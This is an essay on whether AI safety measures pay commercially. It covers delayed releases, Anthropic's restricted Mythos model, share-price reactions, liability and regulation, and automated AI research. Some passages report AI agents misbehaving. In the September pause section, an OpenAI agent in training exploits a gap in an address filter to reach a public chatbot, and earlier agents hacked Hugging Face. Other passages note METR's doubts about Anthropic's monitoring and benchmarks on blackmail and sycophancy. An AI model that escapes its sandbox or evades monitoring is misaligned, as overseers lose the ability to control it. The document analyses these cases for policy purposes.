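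The evaluation group METR had much better access than any customer. On 20 October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

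METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review had no visible effect on the share offering four weeks later. This is not surprising, since investors were mostly valuing the company on future sales and METR had agreed that the current risk was low. But if the problems METR found don't affect the share price, Anthropic has little financial reason to fix them before the models become more capable.

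Anthropic gave outsiders material that made it look worse, which a more secretive company would not have done, so it would be unfair to conclude that it is less safe than developers with no critical reviews. If customers and journalists punished it for sharing that material, its rivals would have a reason to keep reviewers out.

Some of the people who follow AI safety most closely have turned against Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before the share sale. Some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. A few days before trading began, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than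 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, where they heard from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety.

The critics and the investors were judging different things. Business customers want a model that works, protects their data and doesn't embarrass them. The critics object to how fast Anthropic is developing more powerful models, and that speed may be part of what attracts those customers. A company can therefore deserve its good reputation with customers and still increase the danger that worries the critics.

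Staff are probably the most useful check on whether a company lives up to its reputation for safety, because they can see what outsiders cannot and are expensive to replace. Some of Anthropic's staff joined because of its principles, so they may leave if it abandons them. This pressure is weaker if those who stay own very valuable shares, or if the most worried people leave first, since the remaining staff are less likely to object.

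Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, independent experts with access like an employee's, could make reputations for safety more accurate. He writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. If they can publish their findings without the company's approval, customers who care about safety will have better evidence than the developer's own report, but the evaluators cannot make other customers care about safety.

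## What did it cost to delay or withhold a model?

Delay is one of the few safety measures that customers can see for themselves. It also looks like one of the most expensive, because the company has already paid for a product that it isn't selling. While the model waits, the company loses roughly:

days of delay × (daily profit with the new model − daily profit without it)

Daily profit without the model is rarely zero, since most developers keep selling older models. But if rivals permanently win customers during the delay, the developer keeps losing profit after the release.

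### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in February 2019 but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

By the end of August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and released a copy using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and the chipmaker Nvidia had described a model more than five times as large. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

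Delaying the full release of GPT-2 cost OpenAI no sales because the company had no commercial product until June 2020. The delay also didn't deter its most important investor, Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, halfway through the staged release. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and the decision did bring GPT-2 far more attention than research models usually got.

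### Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023. The company wanted more time for safety testing and did not want to set off a race. OpenAI set one off anyway by releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

Anthropic's delay in launching Claude may be the most expensive delay of all, though nobody can reliably estimate its cost. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's annual revenue was about $1.6 billion and Anthropic's was about $100 million. If an earlier launch would have won Anthropic even a tenth of OpenAI's sales, the delay cost it $160 million a year, more than its entire revenue. But Anthropic was a small company with limited computing power, and it might not have offered Claude as a free website that anyone could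 try, which Christiano considers the main reason for ChatGPT's success. Anthropic survived and later built up sales to businesses, but OpenAI kept a large lead among consumers for years.

Delaying GPT-4 cost less. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic opened Claude to customers. In those seven months, OpenAI adjusted the model and had more than 50 outside experts look for dangers. In OpenAI's tests, the finished model was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests and 40 percent more likely to give factual answers. Customers pay for factual answers, so part of this delay was ordinary product development.

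OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was about $28 million. If releasing GPT-4 seven months earlier would have tripled sales over that period, the delay cost about $33 million, far less than the $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest in January 2023. During the delay, OpenAI launched ChatGPT on an older model, and no rival clearly matched GPT-4 until about a year after its release.

Rushing a release also had costs. Google had held back its chatbot, partly to protect its reputation, then announced Bard in February 2023 in response to ChatGPT. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the press noticed. As with Gemini's pictures a year later, the lasting damage was much smaller than the initial fall in market value.

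### Who got Mythos

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger in 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

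Anthropic said it did not plan to make this model generally available. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In June it released Fable, a version of the model with extra safeguards, to everyone.

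The wait was longer than the two months between those announcements. Amodei said Anthropic first had models of this class in February (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*), so it held them back from general sale for about four months. Outsiders can partly confirm this from Anthropic's 7 April statement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

Alex Stamos, of the security company Corridor, called the restricted programme "really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* and expected openly available models to catch up in about six months. He was roughly right. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

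Anthropic's caution did not protect it from the government's order in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the order barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

### Did scarcity earn money?

Anthropic lost sales and also spent money on the restricted release. It committed up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's next-best model. The higher price may reflect scarcity, the higher cost of running a larger model, or both.

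If compute costs Anthropic 40 cents for every dollar of use at the listed price, the free use and donations would cost it $44 million. To cover that, the roughly 200 participants would have to buy about $73 million of further use, an average of $365,000 each. Microsoft or Google could easily spend that much, but a charity that maintains free software could not. There is no public data on what participants actually spent.

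The larger possible loss is the sales from a general release. A shortage of chips reduces that loss. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that the real difficulty for big cloud companies is deciding which use of their limited computing power to give up. The same reasoning applies to a developer whose chips are all busy. If an hour on a chip earns $10 with an older model and would earn $13 with Mythos, withholding Mythos loses $3 per chip-hour rather than $13.

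Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026, even though Mythos was not on general sale for most of the quarter. Revenue might have grown faster if it had been, but customers evidently still bought a great deal of Anthropic's other products.

Withholding a model can also protect it from imitators. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that leading models lose their value quickly because rivals, mainly in China, train cheaper open models on the leading models' answers. A model that only a few hundred trusted organisations can use is much harder to copy this way. Restricted access also gives large customers a reason to work more closely with the developer, and announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is good advertising for later models that are safe enough to sell.

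Stratechery sympathises with people who regard such warnings as marketing, but accepts that Mythos may have justified a cautious release. It complains that Anthropic's safety decisions so often suit the company's business, which it calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". The criticism is fair for some decisions, such as keeping customers' prompts, if Anthropic ever uses them for training. It is less convincing for Mythos, because Anthropic could have advertised the model's abilities while also selling it widely.

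Restricted access has since become a regular part of Anthropic's business. In October it expanded its programme for security professionals into three levels, with fewer blocked requests for those who qualify, and moved the original Mythos participants into one of them. The company can therefore sell its models' most sensitive abilities to some customers and not others, which should make future restrictions cheaper than the one in the spring.

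### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI also paused work on its strongest models in 2026, but in response to a failure. On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. Instead, it found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. OpenAI planned to resume only after confirming the repair and testing the system against further attacks.

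This was OpenAI's second such pause. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had already tightened its security after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but that the improvements were not good enough.

Stopping training is harder on a developer than holding back a finished model, because expensive chips may stand idle and every later model may be delayed. There is no public estimate of what this pause cost OpenAI. Part of that cost should count as repair, because the company had relied on a barrier that didn't work. A third escape could also have cost much more than the pause, particularly if the agents had damaged another company's systems.

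### What Anthropic decided in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that this delay, unlike OpenAI's pause, did not follow an incident. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

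Anthropic is also reassigning staff. Nolan reports that it had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no end date. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. At $500,000 a year each, 100 people would cost $50 million, less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue. Losing their work on new models costs the company more.

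Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which had not reached the standard it wanted for more capable models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that this had delayed some launches. Several news reports treated the two decisions as one. The six-week delay applies to training a model that doesn't exist yet, while the release pause applies to finished models and has no fixed length. The release pause had probably lasted three weeks at most when Amodei announced it, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

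Amodei added that Anthropic had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. He also announced an experimental 14-day waiting period before the company uses each new frontier model to help build later ones.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that all current models stayed on sale during the delay, so existing customers lost nothing. Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

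Six weeks is still a real concession. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic grew 47 percent in the third quarter, which gives a rough upper limit on the cost. If better models caused all of that growth, and it continued at the same rate, a company six weeks behind schedule would sell about 16 percent less at any given time, or nearly $3 billion on revenue of $17 billion a quarter. The true figure should be well below this, because Anthropic also grows by selling existing models to new customers and expects to recover some of the lost time. Any loss will appear only when the next model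 comes out later than it would have done, so it can't be measured from the 2026 accounts.

### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan, and closed up 15.9 percent, at $106.45. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, reports that the rise added about $190 billion to the company's market value. It also says some in the market thought stronger safety measures had increased trust in the company. If that explained the whole rise, the delay would probably be the most profitable safety measure so far.

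However, this was one company's shares on one day, and they had been trading for only eleven days. They fell more than 10 percent on their second day, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026) puts their low the following week at $73.85, below the $83 offer price. They then gained at least 10 percent in the last session before the announcement, when investors knew nothing about a delay. The 34 percent weekly gain reported on 2 December in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) includes that earlier jump.

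For a share this volatile, a 7 percent rise means little. If its daily moves had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it would rise by at least 7 percent by chance on about one day in four and by at least 15.9 percent on about one in 18.

Over the weekend, rumours had also spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. On Monday, Reuters reported that the company had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose by 11.9 and 10.1 percent that day, though neither had delayed an AI model. Investors could easily have bought Anthropic's shares because its models seemed more powerful than they had thought, rather than to reward its caution.

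The wider market also rose, with the Nasdaq up 1.45 percent, and 정 also suggests that bargain hunters were buying after the shares fell below the offer price. Even investors who bought because of the delay may not have been thinking about safety. Some had worried about AI companies' spending, and delaying a training run postpones a large expense. Others may have expected rivals to slow down too, since Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposals for limits on AI the same day.

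The rise counts against the prediction that investors will punish any delay at once. But investors could easily accept this delay because every product that earned Anthropic money stayed on sale. Withdrawing Fable for six weeks would have been a much better test.

Anthropic's slowdown did not put its share offering at risk either. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as saying that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did, though it would admit outside evaluators regardless. Anthropic slowed down on its own a month later, after investors had bought the shares.

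### Has Anthropic repeatedly given up revenue or lead?

To support his claim that Anthropic has made commercial sacrifices, Amodei links to his 21 October post replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had criticised Anthropic's response to a row over a leaked AI safety bill. Constantin reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. They include holding back Mythos, setting strict biological safeguards that rivals use as a selling point against Claude, and refusing to serve companies under Chinese control.

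The claim about lost revenue is fairly well supported. When Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, an executive told the Financial Times that it would lose sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200 million would be about 4 percent of its annual revenue at the time. The refusal also kept Claude away from possible competitors, so it was not purely a sacrifice. The losses from the Pentagon dispute are better documented, because other companies could name and confirm the contracts Anthropic lost. Losses from biological safeguards are plausible, since many researchers have complained about refusals, but nobody has published an amount.

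It is harder to check how much of its lead Anthropic gave up. Amodei wrote of Mythos, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The dates make this believable. If Anthropic had the model in February and a Chinese rival nearly matched its hacking ability by October, Anthropic kept it off general sale for about half of those eight months.

But most customers don't buy a model for its hacking ability. When Fable went on sale in June, Stratechery wrote that it made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 feel "small and dumb". That is one writer's impression, but it suggests that Anthropic still had a commercial lead after waiting four months. Safety might not account for the whole delay, because Anthropic may also have needed some of that time to find enough chips.

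Outsiders could better judge the cost of holding back a model if Anthropic published the release date and sales it had planned before that decision. The company must make such forecasts to decide how much computing power to buy. It could publish the forecasts after a year or two, when they would be of little use to competitors.

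## What separates the cases that paid from those that did not?

Few companies publish what their safety measures earned, so nobody can rank the cases by profit. But outsiders can compare them on five features that might plausibly matter:

- **Better product:** the measure improves ordinary, harmless use.
- **Protects customer:** the people it protects are the company's own users, buyers or advertisers.
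- **Visible soon:** the company would notice a failure within months.
- **Cheaper with engineering:** better methods reduce the cost.
- **Rivals too:** a law or regulator makes competitors bear the same cost.

| Safety measure | Better product | Protects customer | Visible soon | Cheaper with engineering | Rivals too | Did it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF in InstructGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Very probably |
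| Error budgets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Rust in Android | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Moderating posts on X | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Defences against prompt injection | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Probably |
| Character.AI's limits on teenagers | No | Yes | No | No | No | Probably |
| Waymo's safer driving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not visibly yet |
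| Amazon's verified access checks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Making ChatGPT less flattering | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Training models to refuse | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Blocking sexual images in Grok | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Holding back Mythos | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Delaying Anthropic's next model | No | No | No | No | No | Too early |
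| Classifiers for weapons questions | No | No | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | No | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Holding back the first Claude | No | No | No | No | No | Probably not |

### Which features predict payment?

Whether a measure protects the customer is the best match for whether it paid. All six measures that probably paid protect the customer, and none of the three that probably didn't pay does. Improving the product is a stronger sign that a measure paid, but a measure can pay without it. Of the five measures that clearly improved the product, three probably paid and two are unresolved.

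Visible failures help too, though less reliably. Cheaper engineering can make the loss from a measure small enough to tolerate, but it doesn't make the measure pay. Anthropic's weapons classifiers still bring in no obvious sales, but they now add less than 1 percent to the cost of running a model, down from nearly 24 percent. The table can't show whether it helps when rivals bear the cost too, because Waymo's is the only case in which a regulator clearly imposed the same burden on competitors.

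Several cases don't fit the pattern. Waymo has all five features, yet the business that includes it loses money. The features may predict whether safety work is worth its cost within a business, but they can't make the business profitable. Character.AI's restrictions have only one of the five and probably paid because teenagers brought in little money and lawsuits were expensive. Protection helps sell a product only if customers want it, and many ChatGPT users don't recognise the danger that the less flattering version protects them from. Some preferred the older version.

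Nine resolved cases are too few to prove much. If a feature were assigned at random to six of the nine cases, it would match the six successes exactly about once in 84 tries. But anyone scoring the cases already knows how they ended, and testing five features makes a chance match more likely. Half of the successes (error budgets, Rust and moderation on X) aren't AI safety work in the usual sense. All three failures come from Anthropic, so they may partly reflect one company's choices.

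### Which kinds of safety improve as models do?

Researchers have a larger sample for the related question of whether models become safer just by becoming more capable. If they do, companies will get that safety while pursuing capability, which they already want. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* on the chat models of the time, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. The title is their term for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

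They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, using 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

capability score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂

Here b is the model's result on a test, rescaled so that all the tests have the same average and spread, and w is the test's weight. Principal component analysis chooses the weights that spread the models' scores out as far as possible. This single score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results.

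The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is the same, and −100 percent means it is reversed. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so a safety test that correlated that strongly with capability was hardly measuring anything else.

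| Safety property (test) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 29% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Avoiding harmful choices in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
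| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. Customers also pay for truthful and pleasing answers, which fits InstructGPT's success. More capable models were more sycophantic and had more dangerous knowledge, so a company that pursued only capability would have made both problems worse.

How closely a model's calibration correlates with its accuracy can depend heavily on the measure used. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 percent. The correlation was 95.5 percent on the Brier score, a common measure, but 20 percent on a measure that does not reward a model for being right more often. A developer could therefore report the Brier score and present an ordinary gain in accuracy as a safety improvement.

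These correlations don't establish causation, because the companies that trained the most capable models may also have done more safety training. They can also change. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, notes that truthfulness had been less closely tied to capability in weaker models and predicts a similar change for sycophancy. ChatGPT's history gives this prediction only mixed support. GPT-4o became more flattering while improving at mathematics and coding. GPT-5 flattered less, but OpenAI had by then promised to test for the problem, so greater capability may not be the reason.

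### What later studies found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models through 56 tests and partly confirmed the 2024 result. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests in their own category. Privacy and unsafe behaviour scores were strongly negatively correlated with capability, so more capable models tended to do worse. BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, behaved more like a measure of reasoning. As in OR-Bench, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

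The study also gives a reason to doubt precise correlations. Safety tests in the same category often ranked the models differently, and tests that used another AI as the judge tended to give similar results whatever they were supposed to measure. Some of the correlations in *Safetywashing* may therefore come from how the tests were designed.

The results for agents are also mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and close to zero with resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers expanded the safety comparisons to about 40 models, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16 and the correlation with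 resisting jailbreaks rose to +0.34, so neither relation is well established.

Models of similar capability differed in safety by developer, although each company contributed only a few models. This suggests that safety depends partly on a developer's choices, not only on capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, similarly found that safety training reduced vulnerability more than general improvement would predict. *LPS-Bench* (2026) attributes a larger role to capability. In its tests of agents that operate a computer, those that followed instructions better were generally safer, but some still acted on unchecked assumptions or obeyed hostile users.

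None of these studies measured profit. They suggest that companies will make their models somewhat more truthful and reliable as they improve their products, but will have to pay separately to limit the models' dangerous knowledge and make them resist jailbreaks.

### How the record can mislead

People tend to stop calling a measure "safety" once it makes money. Few now describe instruction-following as a safety measure, and a company whose model invents fewer facts will probably advertise it as more accurate. If the successes are counted as product features, safety work will look less profitable than it is.

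The opposite mistake is to credit safety with money that ordinary capability research earns. Ren and colleagues describe three reasons such research gets labeled as safety work: a well-known safety team did it, a company wanted to look responsible, or a researcher wanted a grant.

Failures can also go unrecorded, because a small company that lost its customers when its filter was too strict or too weak may close without publishing anything. Leaving out the companies with overly strict filters makes safety look cheaper than it is, while leaving out those with weak filters makes neglect look cheaper than it is. Surviving companies also choose what to publish. Google and Amazon had good reason to write about Rust and verified software, but a team whose four-year rewrite failed would have had little reason to write about it.

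Suppose companies try 100 safety measures, and 40 pay. If half of the successes become product features and are no longer counted as safety work, the record contains 20 successes and 60 failures, for a success rate of 25 percent. If half of the failures disappear from the record, it contains 40 successes and 30 failures, for a rate of 57 percent. If both happen, the rate is the correct 40 percent, but only by luck. Nobody knows how many AI safety successes and failures are missing from the record, so the share of successes in the table is not a reliable estimate of the success rate.

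### Making companies pay for harm to others

The table's results are discouraging for measures that protect strangers, but governments can change a company's incentives by raising H, what an incident costs the company. If the victims are outsiders and can sue, H is roughly:

H = s × min(G, A)

G is the harm to the victims, A is what the company can afford to pay, and s is the chance that the victims win. (This leaves out legal fees and bad publicity.)

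Suppose a measure costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million accident by five percentage points. It saves the public an average of $5 million a year. If the victims can't sue, none of that saving goes to the company. If they would win half the time and the company can afford the damages, the company saves $2.5 million a year and the measure pays for itself. If they would win a third of the time, the company saves only about $1.7 million a year and has no financial reason to adopt the measure.

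Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That liability seems to apply more clearly to an agent that breaks into another company's computers than to a chatbot that does what a malicious user wants.

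Europe has a similar gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after a proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn. Recent incidents have also raised the question of who should pay when an agent causes harm during testing, before anyone has bought it.

Even a strong right to sue works slowly, as the families suing OpenAI have found.

Insurance can turn a rare loss into a yearly bill. If a company has a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 million loss, an insurer might charge $1.2 million a year, which covers the expected loss of $1 million and leaves a margin. If a safety measure halved the risk and the insurer halved the price, the company would save $600,000 on insurance in the first year, even if it would have gone decades without an accident anyway.

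This works only if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen, which is difficult when even METR, which had unusual access, was unsure how well Anthropic could detect danger. An insured company may also take less care because the insurer will pay for its losses. Insurers can also decline to cover AI losses. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude such losses from business policies.

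### Regulators and the bills before Congress

The US Federal Trade Commission can already make careless behaviour more expensive by using its existing power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its 2026 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic warned of significant costs and changes to its models' design.

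Rules against deception mainly penalize a company for doing less than it promised. That makes false claims about safety riskier, but it could also lead companies to promise less. Rules against unfair practices don't depend on promises, but they concern injury to consumers, so they apply more readily to harm to a chatbot's users than to harm to people who don't use it.

Congress was considering three main AI bills in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

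- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- **FRONTIER Act:** Trahan's revised bill is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **SAFE AI Act:** This draft by two Democrats and a Republican would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet safety standards before use, even within the company. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

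An approval rule gives a company far more reason to pay for safety than a small fine does. If a new model would earn $1 billion in profit and an extra $20 million of testing raised its chance of approval from 90 to 95 percent, the testing would be worth $50 million to the developer. American rivals would need approval too, so they couldn't win customers by skipping the work. But a company can also pass an evaluation by preparing for the test without reducing the danger.

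The SAFE AI Act would also require developers to report incidents, and its sponsors promise civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A regulator can punish a missing report within months, without waiting for a disaster. Such penalties would give companies a regular reason to maintain their safeguards, but only if the reports contain information about the real risk.

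Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be September 2028 if it became law in March 2027. The government's emergency powers to stop dangerous models would take effect almost immediately. The White House has moved faster on external audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

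All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Uniform rules would be cheaper to follow, but weak national rules could stop states from requiring more.

Companies also try to influence the rules. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models harder to block than they are under existing law. If he is right, even a company that already pays for many safeguards may not want the government to require them of everyone.

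### What should public money pay for?

In *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023), Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that governments and charities should look for alignment work that reduces large risks a lot relative to how much more useful it makes AI systems. Companies already have good reason to make their systems more useful, so a public grant for that might just replace money a company would have spent. Work that mainly protects outsiders is more likely to go undone. Based on their correlations, Ren and colleagues similarly recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that greater model capability alone won't solve.

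Funders can't always tell which work companies will neglect. Rust's effect on development speed surprised even Google, and a funder that rejected RLHF as too commercial might have delayed it.

Paying for research also doesn't make a company use the result. A government could fund a better weapons classifier, but the developer would still have to run it on every request and handle complaints from chemists whose legitimate requests it blocked. Public money may therefore do most good when it funds work to reduce the computing that such measures need, as Anthropic's researchers did for their classifiers. A company that would never have accepted the original amount of computing might accept the smaller amount to avoid trouble with a regulator.

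Safety research that only partly succeeds can even do harm, which Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". Suppose an AI system would bring its developer $50 million and be worth the same to society, before counting accidents. An accident would cost the developer $100 million and society $1 billion. The developer will release the system if the chance of an accident is below 50 percent, but society benefits only if the chance is below 5 percent. At 60 percent, the developer keeps the system off the market. If publicly funded research cuts the chance to 20 percent, the developer expects to gain $30 million and releases the system, while society expects to lose $150 million.

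Further research could bring the risk below 5 percent. Until then, a government could make the developer pay the full cost of an accident or refuse to license the system. For this reason, Guest and colleagues recommend combining support for alignment with rules on deployment.

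## How much do safety measures slow automated AI research?

Most of the measures so far reduce a company's sales or take up compute or staff time. In automated AI research, where AI systems do most of the work of building new models, the main drawback is delay. A developer that checks its AI researchers' work will usually finish its next model later. Because each model helps to build the one after it, these delays can add up.

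### How much of the research AI now does

AI systems can do many of the jobs in AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model succeeds at it half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached as much as 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

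A model can finish long tasks without speeding up research as a whole very much, so METR looked for a speedup inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

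Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the test scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz concedes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but the unreleased models make that hard to believe.

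There is also a dispute about how much of the acceleration AI caused. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour can come from people or AI:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46 percent, and doubling compute alone raises it by 37 percent. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. When Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

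Either way, AI must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than it speeds up the company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, guesses that doubling the overall pace of progress requires speeding up researchers about tenfold. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally to software progress, labour has to grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

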